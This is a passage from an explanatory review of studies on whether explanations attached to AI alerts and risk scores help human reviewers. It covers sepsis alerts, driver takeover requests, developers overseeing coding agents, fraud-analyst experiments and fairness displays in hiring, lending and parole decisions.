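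TREWS, an explained alert, puts an icon in the clinician's patient list without interrupting their work. Clicking the icon opens a page with the factors that led to the alert, the estimated probabilities of severe sepsis and death, and the status of the patient's sepsis treatment. The page then prompts the clinician to enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on.

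Doctors and other senior clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours and 53% within one. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The published counts allow a rough check of those judgements. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients whose records later met the criteria for sepsis, and about 25% of the others. They were clearly telling the two groups apart, but they dismissed nearly three in ten alerts for patients who met the criteria. Some of the mismatch may come from the criteria, since experts disagree on how to identify sepsis from records.

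The reasons on the page may have encouraged people to respond, but so may the relatively low number of false alerts, the staff's earlier training or the weekly emails tracking each unit's responses. All the hospitals used the same general design, and nobody compared it with a version without the reasons.

Clinicians were more likely to respond promptly in emergency departments and when they had recently used the system. They were less likely to do so when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the evidence on overload. In the evening and at night, they were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who did have sepsis. They were also more likely to dismiss these alerts when the patient was younger or lacked typical symptoms. The dismissals of patients without typical symptoms are worrying because doctors are most likely to miss sepsis in these patients unaided,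 and a list of reasons may also be least convincing in their cases.

### Why the lower mortality doesn't prove that TREWS saved lives

The best-known result concerns 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

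All of these patients had an alert, so comparing prompt with slow responses cannot show how many would have died without TREWS. It also can't establish that prompt confirmation made the difference, because patients were not randomized to prompt or slow responses. Clinicians probably confirm obvious cases faster, and those patients might have got good treatment anyway. A doctor who answers alerts promptly may also be more attentive in general or working on a quieter ward.

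A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 500 patients have obvious sepsis and a 12% chance of dying, while another 500 have a confusing illness and a 20% chance. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and confirming has no effect on survival. Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 88 die (14.7%), compared with 72 of the other 400 (18%). Even though confirmation has no effect, the gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the TREWS study.

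The researchers adjusted for recorded differences of this kind, but unrecorded ones could still have produced the gap in the real data, since a medical record doesn't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers are also entitled to revenue from the system's licence.

The association with earlier treatment is more direct. When a clinician confirmed an alert for a true case within three hours, the typical patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than after a dismissal or a slower response. But this comparison has the same weakness, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to both confirm the alert and order antibiotics.

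### Randomised trials of alerts

Randomised trials avoid this problem by choosing at random which patients' doctors get an alert. Few researchers have run them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis warning systems in emergency departments. Most used past records, and only one was a randomised trial.

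Taj and colleagues describe two randomised sepsis trials. The first involved 598 patients with sepsis at an American emergency department. In the intervention group, the doctor saw a passive flag and a pharmacist got an automatic message. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours under standard care. These patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

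This trial is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that an alert can improve care, but it tested the flag and the pharmacist's message together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pharmacist may have mattered more, as a second recipient whose job is to get medicines to patients.

The other trial, which included 574 patients in Thailand, randomly assigned shifts in an emergency department to use either a machine-learning alert on a shared screen or a conventional alert based on fixed rules. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the conventional one. The median wait was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes compared with 50. Since both groups had alerts, the trial measured the benefit of a better detector, not of having an alert at all. Staff also knew which alert they were using, which may have affected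 how hard they tried.

The largest trials tested alerts based on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In a 2024 Taiwanese trial with 15,965 patients, doctors received a report and a warning when software predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the software had classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

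A 2025 trial at another Taiwanese hospital sent doctors an on-screen alert when a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly. Among 13,631 patients, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other patients, but deaths within 30 days did not differ. More high-risk patients in the alert group saw a heart specialist, which seems to explain the extra diagnoses. Taj and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias because the researchers had changed the follow-up period and the definition of the main outcome.

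Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of May 2026, and this 2025 trial was the most recent to meet their criteria. None of the nine studies compared an alert with an explanation to the same alert without one. The trials support sending accurate alerts to people who can act on them, but they don't show whether adding an explanation helps.

### When only seconds remain

Some partly automated cars let the driver read or play a game until the car meets a situation it can't handle. The car then sends a takeover request, and the driver has a few seconds to start steering or braking. Driving is therefore a useful test of explanations under time pressure.

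*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these requests. In one large collection of results, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to regain control, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Designing for the average is dangerous because most drivers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. If nine drivers take two seconds each and a tenth takes nine seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a three-second warning is too short for the tenth driver.

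Existing cars may allow even less time. In tests with two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that takeover requests came only about half a second before the car left its lane, which is too little time for any explanation to be useful.

Reaction speed is also a poor measure of success. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Drivers may mistake a warning for a false alarm if it comes too early.

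Experiments on telling drivers why they must take over have produced mixed results. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, tested 31 young drivers in a simulator. Some messages mentioned an accident ahead, while others said only that slowing down would reduce collisions or that not slowing down would increase them. Mentioning the accident cut the average takeover time by 0.88 seconds, from about 2.5 seconds to 1.7. At the speeds in the experiment, a car travels 10 to 13 metres in the time saved.

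But the experiment had a serious flaw. When the message gave no reason, an experimenter also pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing down by itself. Drivers who felt the car slowing may have seen less need to act, which could explain some or all of the difference. The drivers also had nothing else to do, so they may have been watching the road already.

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, gave 23 drivers a game to play on a tablet. A beep signalled that they had 15 seconds to take over. In one version, a spoken explanation followed the beep, describing an erratic car ahead and suggesting that its driver might be ill or drunk. The English version is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. One participant said they "forgot because the explanation distracted me".

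Drivers much preferred a spoken notice 15 seconds before the beep to the beep alone. Thirteen of the 23 ranked early notice with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. Drivers felt the least time pressure when the early notice came without an explanation, rating it 2.5 on average on a 20-point scale, compared with 5.4 with the explanation and 6.6 for the beep alone. Wiehr and colleagues did not report takeover times, so these results don't show whether early notice made drivers faster.

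An alert can also help people choose the right action without speeding up their first reaction. When 25 drivers in another simulator saw a safe path or an arrow drawn over the road, they reacted no faster than usual, but more of them correctly braked or changed lanes. When people have only a few seconds to act, a short instruction is therefore likely to be more useful than an explanation of why the software reached its limit. Any longer explanation should come before time runs short.

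Card payments leave even less time for human judgement. The software usually has to answer while the customer is at the till, which is too soon for a person to review the payment. So the bank has to choose a default, such as declining the payment, and let a reviewer use the explanation afterwards to decide whether to unblock the card.

### Developers overseeing software agents

Software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks on their own, give people more time to step in, but people don't necessarily use it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's account of its reasoning as it worked. They set restrictions and agreed a plan beforehand, and checked the code afterwards.

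The developers had good reasons for this. They often split work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, which left little to watch. Some also found that correcting an agent partway through a task didn't work, so they had to stop it and start again. When they did step in, they were often reacting to a crude sign of trouble, such as an unusually long run, rather than to anything in the agent's explanation.

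The study had only 17 developers, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Habits may also change as people give agents longer tasks, because an error early in a long task can spoil all the work that depends on it. An organisation that expects developers to catch such errors would do better to have the agent stop for approval before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, than to rely on someone reading its explanations as they scroll past.

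## Whether explanations improve what reviewers decide

When an alert reaches the right person in time, its explanation is worth including only if that person judges the case better with it than with the score alone.

A test of whether explanations improve decisions has to compare reviewers who see a score and an explanation with reviewers who see only the score. If the comparison group has no score either, any improvement might come from the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of a well-known 2018 experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. In that experiment, five anaesthetists got better at spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations, but they were not tested with the predictions alone.

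### 3,735 reviews with and without explanations

The most thorough comparison of explanations for risk scores comes from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews covering card fraud, credit, income and risks in pregnancy. The researchers balanced the cases across decision thresholds. Participants always saw the model's score and the case details, and for most cases they also saw attributions from one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ mainly in how they treat missing inputs. The remaining cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

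None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios for a correct decision, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 and averaged slightly below 1. Typical reviews were no faster either.

Three versions clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.58. If a reviewer would feel strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 50%. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, on otherwise identical screens, so differences between people or screens can't easily account for the extra confidence.

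The accuracy result is less certain. The version with the best ratio, 1.19, has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right in 70% of cases without an explanation, they might be right in 66% to 80% with this version. The experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit, but it can't rule out that a particular version helps modestly.

Overall accuracy can also stay flat when reviewers catch more errors but override more good decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably see rising confidence without rising accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias, but their results don't show that people accepted more wrong scores when they had an explanation.

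Participants seem to have relied on the model in general. They were more likely to be wrong the further its score was from the true outcome, and the size of that error affected their accuracy much more than any explanation did. Some of this would happen even if they ignored the model, because cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. The five professional analysts were not measurably more accurate than the other participants, but that is too small a group to settle the matter. The experiment also could not show whether reviewers learn to use explanations better over months of work.

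### What students did with SHAP in 2019

An older study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), provides firmer evidence that the effect can be very small. It reports two experiments with 159 people, mostly students. In the first, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's score and then with SHAP attributions as well.

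The students were right 59% of the time before they saw the attributions and 61% afterwards. The researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, and ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more. This is better evidence against a useful benefit than a statistically nonsignificant result alone. But the students were undergraduates using a model with only five inputs, and professionals with more complicated cases might benefit more.

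The explanations did affect what people thought about, but they had no measurable effect on accuracy. In the second experiment, participants judged predictions about pupils' maths results. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large weight to the number of absences. Of the 29 participants who saw this, 11 mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with two of the 20 who didn't. Pointing reviewers to an input is probably most useful when they have information about it that the model lacks, and these participants had no information about the pupils beyond what was on the screen.

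### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional analysts reviewing real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had scores in the range that the retailer normally sent for human review. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details and the model's score, and finally an attribution as well, from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter.

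Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, later tested the same three analysts on new payments. They added two dummy explanations, one that highlighted inputs at random and one that highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

| Information shown | 2021: correct | 2021: time | 2024: correct | 2024: frauds caught | 2024: time | 2024: value lost |
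|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 49% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 49% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 s | 82% | 38% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 s | 83% | 39% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 s | 81% | 41% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With random inputs | – | – | 83% | 39% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81% | 30% | 62 s | 9.7% |

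In the first study, the score seemed to make the analysts' decisions worse, and the explanations seemed to reverse most of that decline. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran the study, reported that the improvement over the score alone, from 51% to between 57% and 60%, was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain as significant.

The 2021 accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because the researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the payments the retailer normally reviews. When the analysts saw the score, they approved about 77% of the payments, which might have been sensible in their usual job. But approving 77 out of 100 payments when 50 are fraudulent means letting through at least 27 frauds, so accuracy can't exceed 73%.

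The second study used the normal 15% fraud rate and let analysts pass suspicious payments to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Seeing the score raised their accuracy from 77% to 82% instead of lowering it.

### Why the measure of success mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure of success with percent dollar regret, an estimate of how much of the achievable value the retailer lost through wrong decisions. Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a wrongly declined payment as equally bad, and it gives a $10 payment the same weight as a $1,000 one.

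In their main calculation, approving a fraud costs the retailer three times the payment's value, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. Declining a good payment costs 0.8 times its value. That comes from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future business is worth three times the current payment. Approving a good payment is worth four times its value, counting the sale and that future business. The share of value lost is therefore:

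(3 × approved frauds + 0.8 × declined good payments) / (4 × all good payments)

Each term is a total in dollars. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 payments of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Approving everything would be 85% accurate but would cost $4,500, or 13% of the achievable value. Catching ten of the frauds but wrongly declining 20 good payments would be less accurate (75%) but would also cost less ($3,100, or 9%).

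In the experiment, the analysts never matched the 85% accuracy they could have achieved by approving every payment. They were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most value with it, though the differences in value lost could be due to chance. Seeing the score raised their accuracy by 6 points, mostly because they declined fewer good payments. They caught no more fraud, and the value lost hardly changed.

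None of the explanations significantly improved the decisions on any measure, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by 14 to 16 seconds per payment. At the speeds in the table, an analyst could review about 70 payments an hour with the score alone and 53 with SHAP. But the analysts more often said they were sure of their decisions when they had an explanation.

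The analysts' decisions were about as good with dummy explanations as with real ones, which suggests that the real ones didn't help them much. They could tell the difference, since they rated the quality of the information much lower with the dummies. But they saw the dummies last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

The study was too small to show that explanations are harmless. Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the margin of error for a difference in the share of frauds caught was about 16 percentage points. The fall from 49% to 38% with SHAP could be chance or a serious loss. With each of the three real explanations, the analysts approved more payments and caught fewer frauds than with the score alone. If that pattern isn't due to chance, explanations made them less willing to decline a payment.

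### Doctors advised by a biased model

Explanations should help most when they reveal why a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes how researchers deliberately trained some models to use bad shortcuts. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A biased model's heatmap might highlight areas of low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia.

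Without any model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A model without deliberate bias raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. For biased models, the 95% interval for the effect of adding heatmaps ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat, but clinicians who saw them with a biased model still did much worse than with no model.

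A doctor who sees a heatmap with a bright patch over the bones has to realise that bone density indicates age, suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut, and then disregard its advice. A plain warning that the model gives too much weight to age would be easier to use, but whoever writes it would already have to know about the fault.

### The wider record

Reviewers can also make a good model's decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance. The combination tended to do best when people alone were better than the AI alone.

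A much larger successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how one lender's reviewers will do.

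They do, however, suggest that before adding explanations, the lender should check whether its model is already better than its reviewers at deciding borderline cases. If it is, asking reviewers to choose freely will probably increase errors. The lender might still want a person involved for other reasons, such as hearing an applicant's objections.

### Explanations that people can check cheaply

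Some experiments have found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether images showed melanoma. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well, a statistically significant difference. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

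These explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning, and the doctor could check them against the image. That may be why they worked, but explanations don't always help with medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the image areas that influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

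Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested more directly how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Checking a clearly marked route through a hard maze takes much less work than solving the maze. With explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard and the explanations made checking easier. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake.

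Unlike a marked route, an attribution for a loan application can be checked only in part. "Missed payment in March: 5 points" contains a fact and a weight. The reviewer can check the fact in seconds if the payment record is one click away, but has no independent way to tell whether a missed payment should add 5 points, 3 or 8. This may be one reason attributions have improved accuracy so little in the fraud experiments, where the payment details were already on the screen.

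Some apparent benefits may also come from the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better decisions with explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 85% of advice instead of 70%, whether or not the advice is right. Their accuracy would rise by 15 percentage points if all the advice were right, but they would catch only 15% of wrong advice instead of 30%. An experiment without wrong advice can't distinguish greater acceptance of advice from better judgement.

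### Staff who knew something the model didn't

People can sometimes resist wrong scores without any explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff received a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, so the researchers could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

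Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The study wasn't a randomised experiment and can't show exactly which information led them to doubt a score, but it does show that experienced staff can catch some of a model's errors in real work. Laboratory studies that give participants little outside information might not reveal this.

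For the lender, the equivalent would be giving reviewers access to recent bank statements or letting them phone the applicant.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Another approach is to change when reviewers see the model's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. People had to decide for themselves first, ask to see the recommendation, or wait for it to appear.

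In an experiment with 199 people, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these methods than when they were shown only the recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The methods also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, so a tired or uninterested reviewer may benefit less.

Asking for an initial judgement doesn't necessarily make an attribution more useful. The students in the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues had already answered once when they saw SHAP, and the neurosurgeons first read the scans without AI. The explanation added little in both cases. Deciding first probably helps because people examine the evidence before the model's answer influences them.

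Having reviewers decide before they see the score is harder with alerts, because an alert reveals that the score is near the limit. The lender could still hide whether an applicant scored 19% or 21% until the reviewer had recorded a provisional decision and a reason. This would add little time to a 12-minute review, but it would be a much bigger delay for a fraud analyst who takes 51 seconds per payment.

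### A procedure for investigating alerts

Guidance on how to investigate a case may help reviewers more than an explanation of how the model scored it. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial security operations centre to develop a procedure for junior analysts, who decide which alerts to pass to senior colleagues.

The procedure has four stages. Analysts first check whether the alert is relevant, including how specific and how old the rule behind it is. They then look at the alert's history and other alerts from around the same time. Next, they examine the logs, the network traffic and the affected computer. Finally, they look for evidence of an attack and check whether it succeeded. The procedure specifies what information to gather but leaves the decision to the analysts.

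Five analysts used the procedure and five did not. On the alerts for which a senior analyst had established the right answer, analysts with the procedure were right 92% of the time and those without it 82%. The whole difference came from alerts that should have been escalated. Analysts with the procedure escalated 39 of these 44, compared with 29 for those without it. Both groups correctly dismissed 53 of the 56 alerts that should not have been escalated.

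On these alerts, the procedure seems to have improved sensitivity, since analysts caught more attacks without raising more false alarms. But each group also made 300 judgements on other alerts, which the senior analyst had not assessed and which did not come from the simulated attacks. Analysts with the procedure escalated in 25 of these judgements, compared with 15 in the other group, so they may also have become somewhat more willing to escalate, which makes the result a little less clear.

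The experiment was small, and the researchers didn't assign analysts at random. The first five recruits received the procedure and extra training, and the next five formed the comparison group. Two analysts in the comparison group accounted for nine of its 15 missed escalations, so a different set of recruits might have produced a much smaller gap. The senior analyst who set the right answers had also helped design the procedure.

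In a follow-up, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) built the procedure into the analysts' software, giving each alert a tab for each stage. The software filled in some of the information and prepared searches for more, which analysts could run with a click. Four new analysts tried it on 18 alerts from the earlier work.

For alerts about real attacks, analysts with the tool always looked at related alerts, while an earlier group without it did so half the time. Analysts with the tool also took fewer steps, with a median of 5.5 per attack alert compared with 8 for the earlier group. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of the analysts' decisions, so it is unclear whether the tool helped them catch more attacks.

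In a lending version of this procedure, a reviewer could start by checking that the applicant's data are current, then look for earlier applications, recent changes in income and evidence that the model hasn't used. An attribution could help the reviewer decide which input to check first. Nobody has yet tested such a procedure against an ordinary explained alert in lending, but it would give reviewers a routine for finding new evidence, which the attributions in the fraud experiments did not.

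## Whether people correct unfair recommendations

Unfair recommendations are harder to catch than wrong ones because a gap between groups shows only across many cases. People can therefore follow an unfair model without making any decision that looks wrong.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct unfair recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Members of the public first added up numbers and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well one of the people they chose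 had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

No alert interrupted the professionals, but the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

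The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The AI influenced the professionals only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender gap. The professionals didn't follow the generic AI less than the fair one, as they would have if they had been correcting for discrimination.

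The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the AI's advice. Most would have earned more by accepting all the advice from either AI, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two on the data used to build it. A lender's staff may face the same conflict between pay and fairness if their bonuses depend on repayments.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said that in their jobs they saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that some reviewers who recognise unfairness won't think it is their job to correct it.

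### Choosing among equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested people who had no warning of bias. They asked 528 Americans to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

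Without AI, participants chose the White majority in 49% of rounds for high-status jobs. When the AI recommended only the White candidates for those jobs, the figure rose to 90%. When the AI recommended only the other two candidates, the figure fell to 9%. When a less extreme AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to stop people from following them. Among people who did so, advice against White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the share choosing mostly White candidates by about 45 percentage points.

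These results are partly explained by the four qualified résumés being about equally good. Following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie, but someone who always does so will reproduce all of the AI's bias without ever choosing a worse candidate. Participants also saw only a few rounds each, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. The experiment shows how easily bias spreads when candidates are hard to tell apart, as loan applicants in a lender's warning zone also are.

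Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas such as a racial group and high status. They appeared about 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that such a test might help.

### Recruiters who could search for others

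Results from Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, are more encouraging. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, an AI has suggested 100 candidates at the start of each search, and recruiters can check the suggestions or skip them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each list, they divided the share of available women who were on it by the share of available men who were, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure.

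The AI's top suggestions had an average ratio of 0.70. Candidates whom recruiters contacted without using the suggestions had a ratio of 0.81, and those contacted by recruiters who checked the suggestions had 0.85. In this last group, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates taken from the AI's list and 0.88 for those the recruiters found afterwards.

The recruiters contacted a more balanced set of people than the AI alone would have. Unlike the participants in the résumé experiment, they could look beyond the AI's suggestions. They probably weren't counting men and women, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. Closer reading may have helped, since the lists became more balanced at each step, from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the candidate.

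It is less clear that combining recruiters with AI worked better than recruiters alone. Recruiters chose when to check the AI's suggestions, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked them, which implies about 0.68 for the others. This difference of roughly 0.03 existed before recruiters acted, and it could explain most of the 0.04 difference between the combined approach and recruiters alone. Randomly choosing the jobs for which recruiters see suggestions would settle the question. Kaya works at Jobindex.

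### A fairness display for parole decisions

None of these studies warned people during the task that an AI had become too unfair. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such an alert in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, none recruited as experts, whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. They had rebuilt the data so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending.

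Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they saw only the candidate's profile. In another, they also saw an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole. In the third, they saw the recommendation alongside a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

A dashed red line on the chart showed how biased the AI was and against which group. Horizontal bars showed how much each input contributed, and pointing at a bar brought up a description of the consequences. A short video explained the chart beforehand.

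The chart measures bias by comparing how often recommendations to deny parole are justified for White and Black candidates. Suppose 70% of the White candidates an AI would refuse go on to reoffend, compared with 50% of the Black candidates it would refuse. The gap is 20 points, and the AI is refusing Black candidates on weaker grounds. To find how much an input contributes to the gap, a developer can shuffle its values among the candidates and recalculate. If shuffling prior crimes cuts the gap from 20 points to 12, the bar for prior crimes shows 8.

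Daish and colleagues took their initial 20% threshold for "high bias" from earlier research and adjusted it after pilot tests. Half the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias.

No real AI produced the recommendations or the charts. The researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time for every group and used random numbers for the bias shown on the charts. This gave them tight control, but it also meant that recommendations shown with a high-bias chart were no more unfair than those shown with a low-bias one, so participants had no actual unfairness in the AI to correct.

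Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the gap in each participant's accuracy between two groups, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy. Between Black and White candidates, the average gap fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with it and 11 with the chart. They concluded that the chart had made decisions significantly fairer than they were without AI.

Other results did not improve. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system's usability score was 73 out of 100 without the chart and 65 with it. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, even though the warning was fairly simple.

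### Gaps that shrink by chance

The number of decisions can explain the fall from 27 points to 11 more simply than the chart does. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with it and 32 with the chart. Smaller samples produce larger differences by chance, and these differences can't cancel out when only their size is counted.

Consider someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time about everyone. In the 8-decision condition, this person judges four Black and four White candidates. The two scores match in about 28% of such sets. They differ by one correct answer, or 25 points, in 44% of sets, by 50 points in 21%, by 75 points in 6%, and by 100 points in just under 1%. The average gap is therefore:

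0.44 × 25 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.06 × 75 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 27 points

For larger samples, the average chance gap is approximately 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of candidates in each group. Doubling the number of decisions divides this gap by about 1.4. The table compares exact chance figures with the experiment's results, in percentage points.

| | No AI (8 decisions) | AI (16 decisions) | AI and chart (32 decisions) |
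|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Chance gap if 60% of answers are right | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
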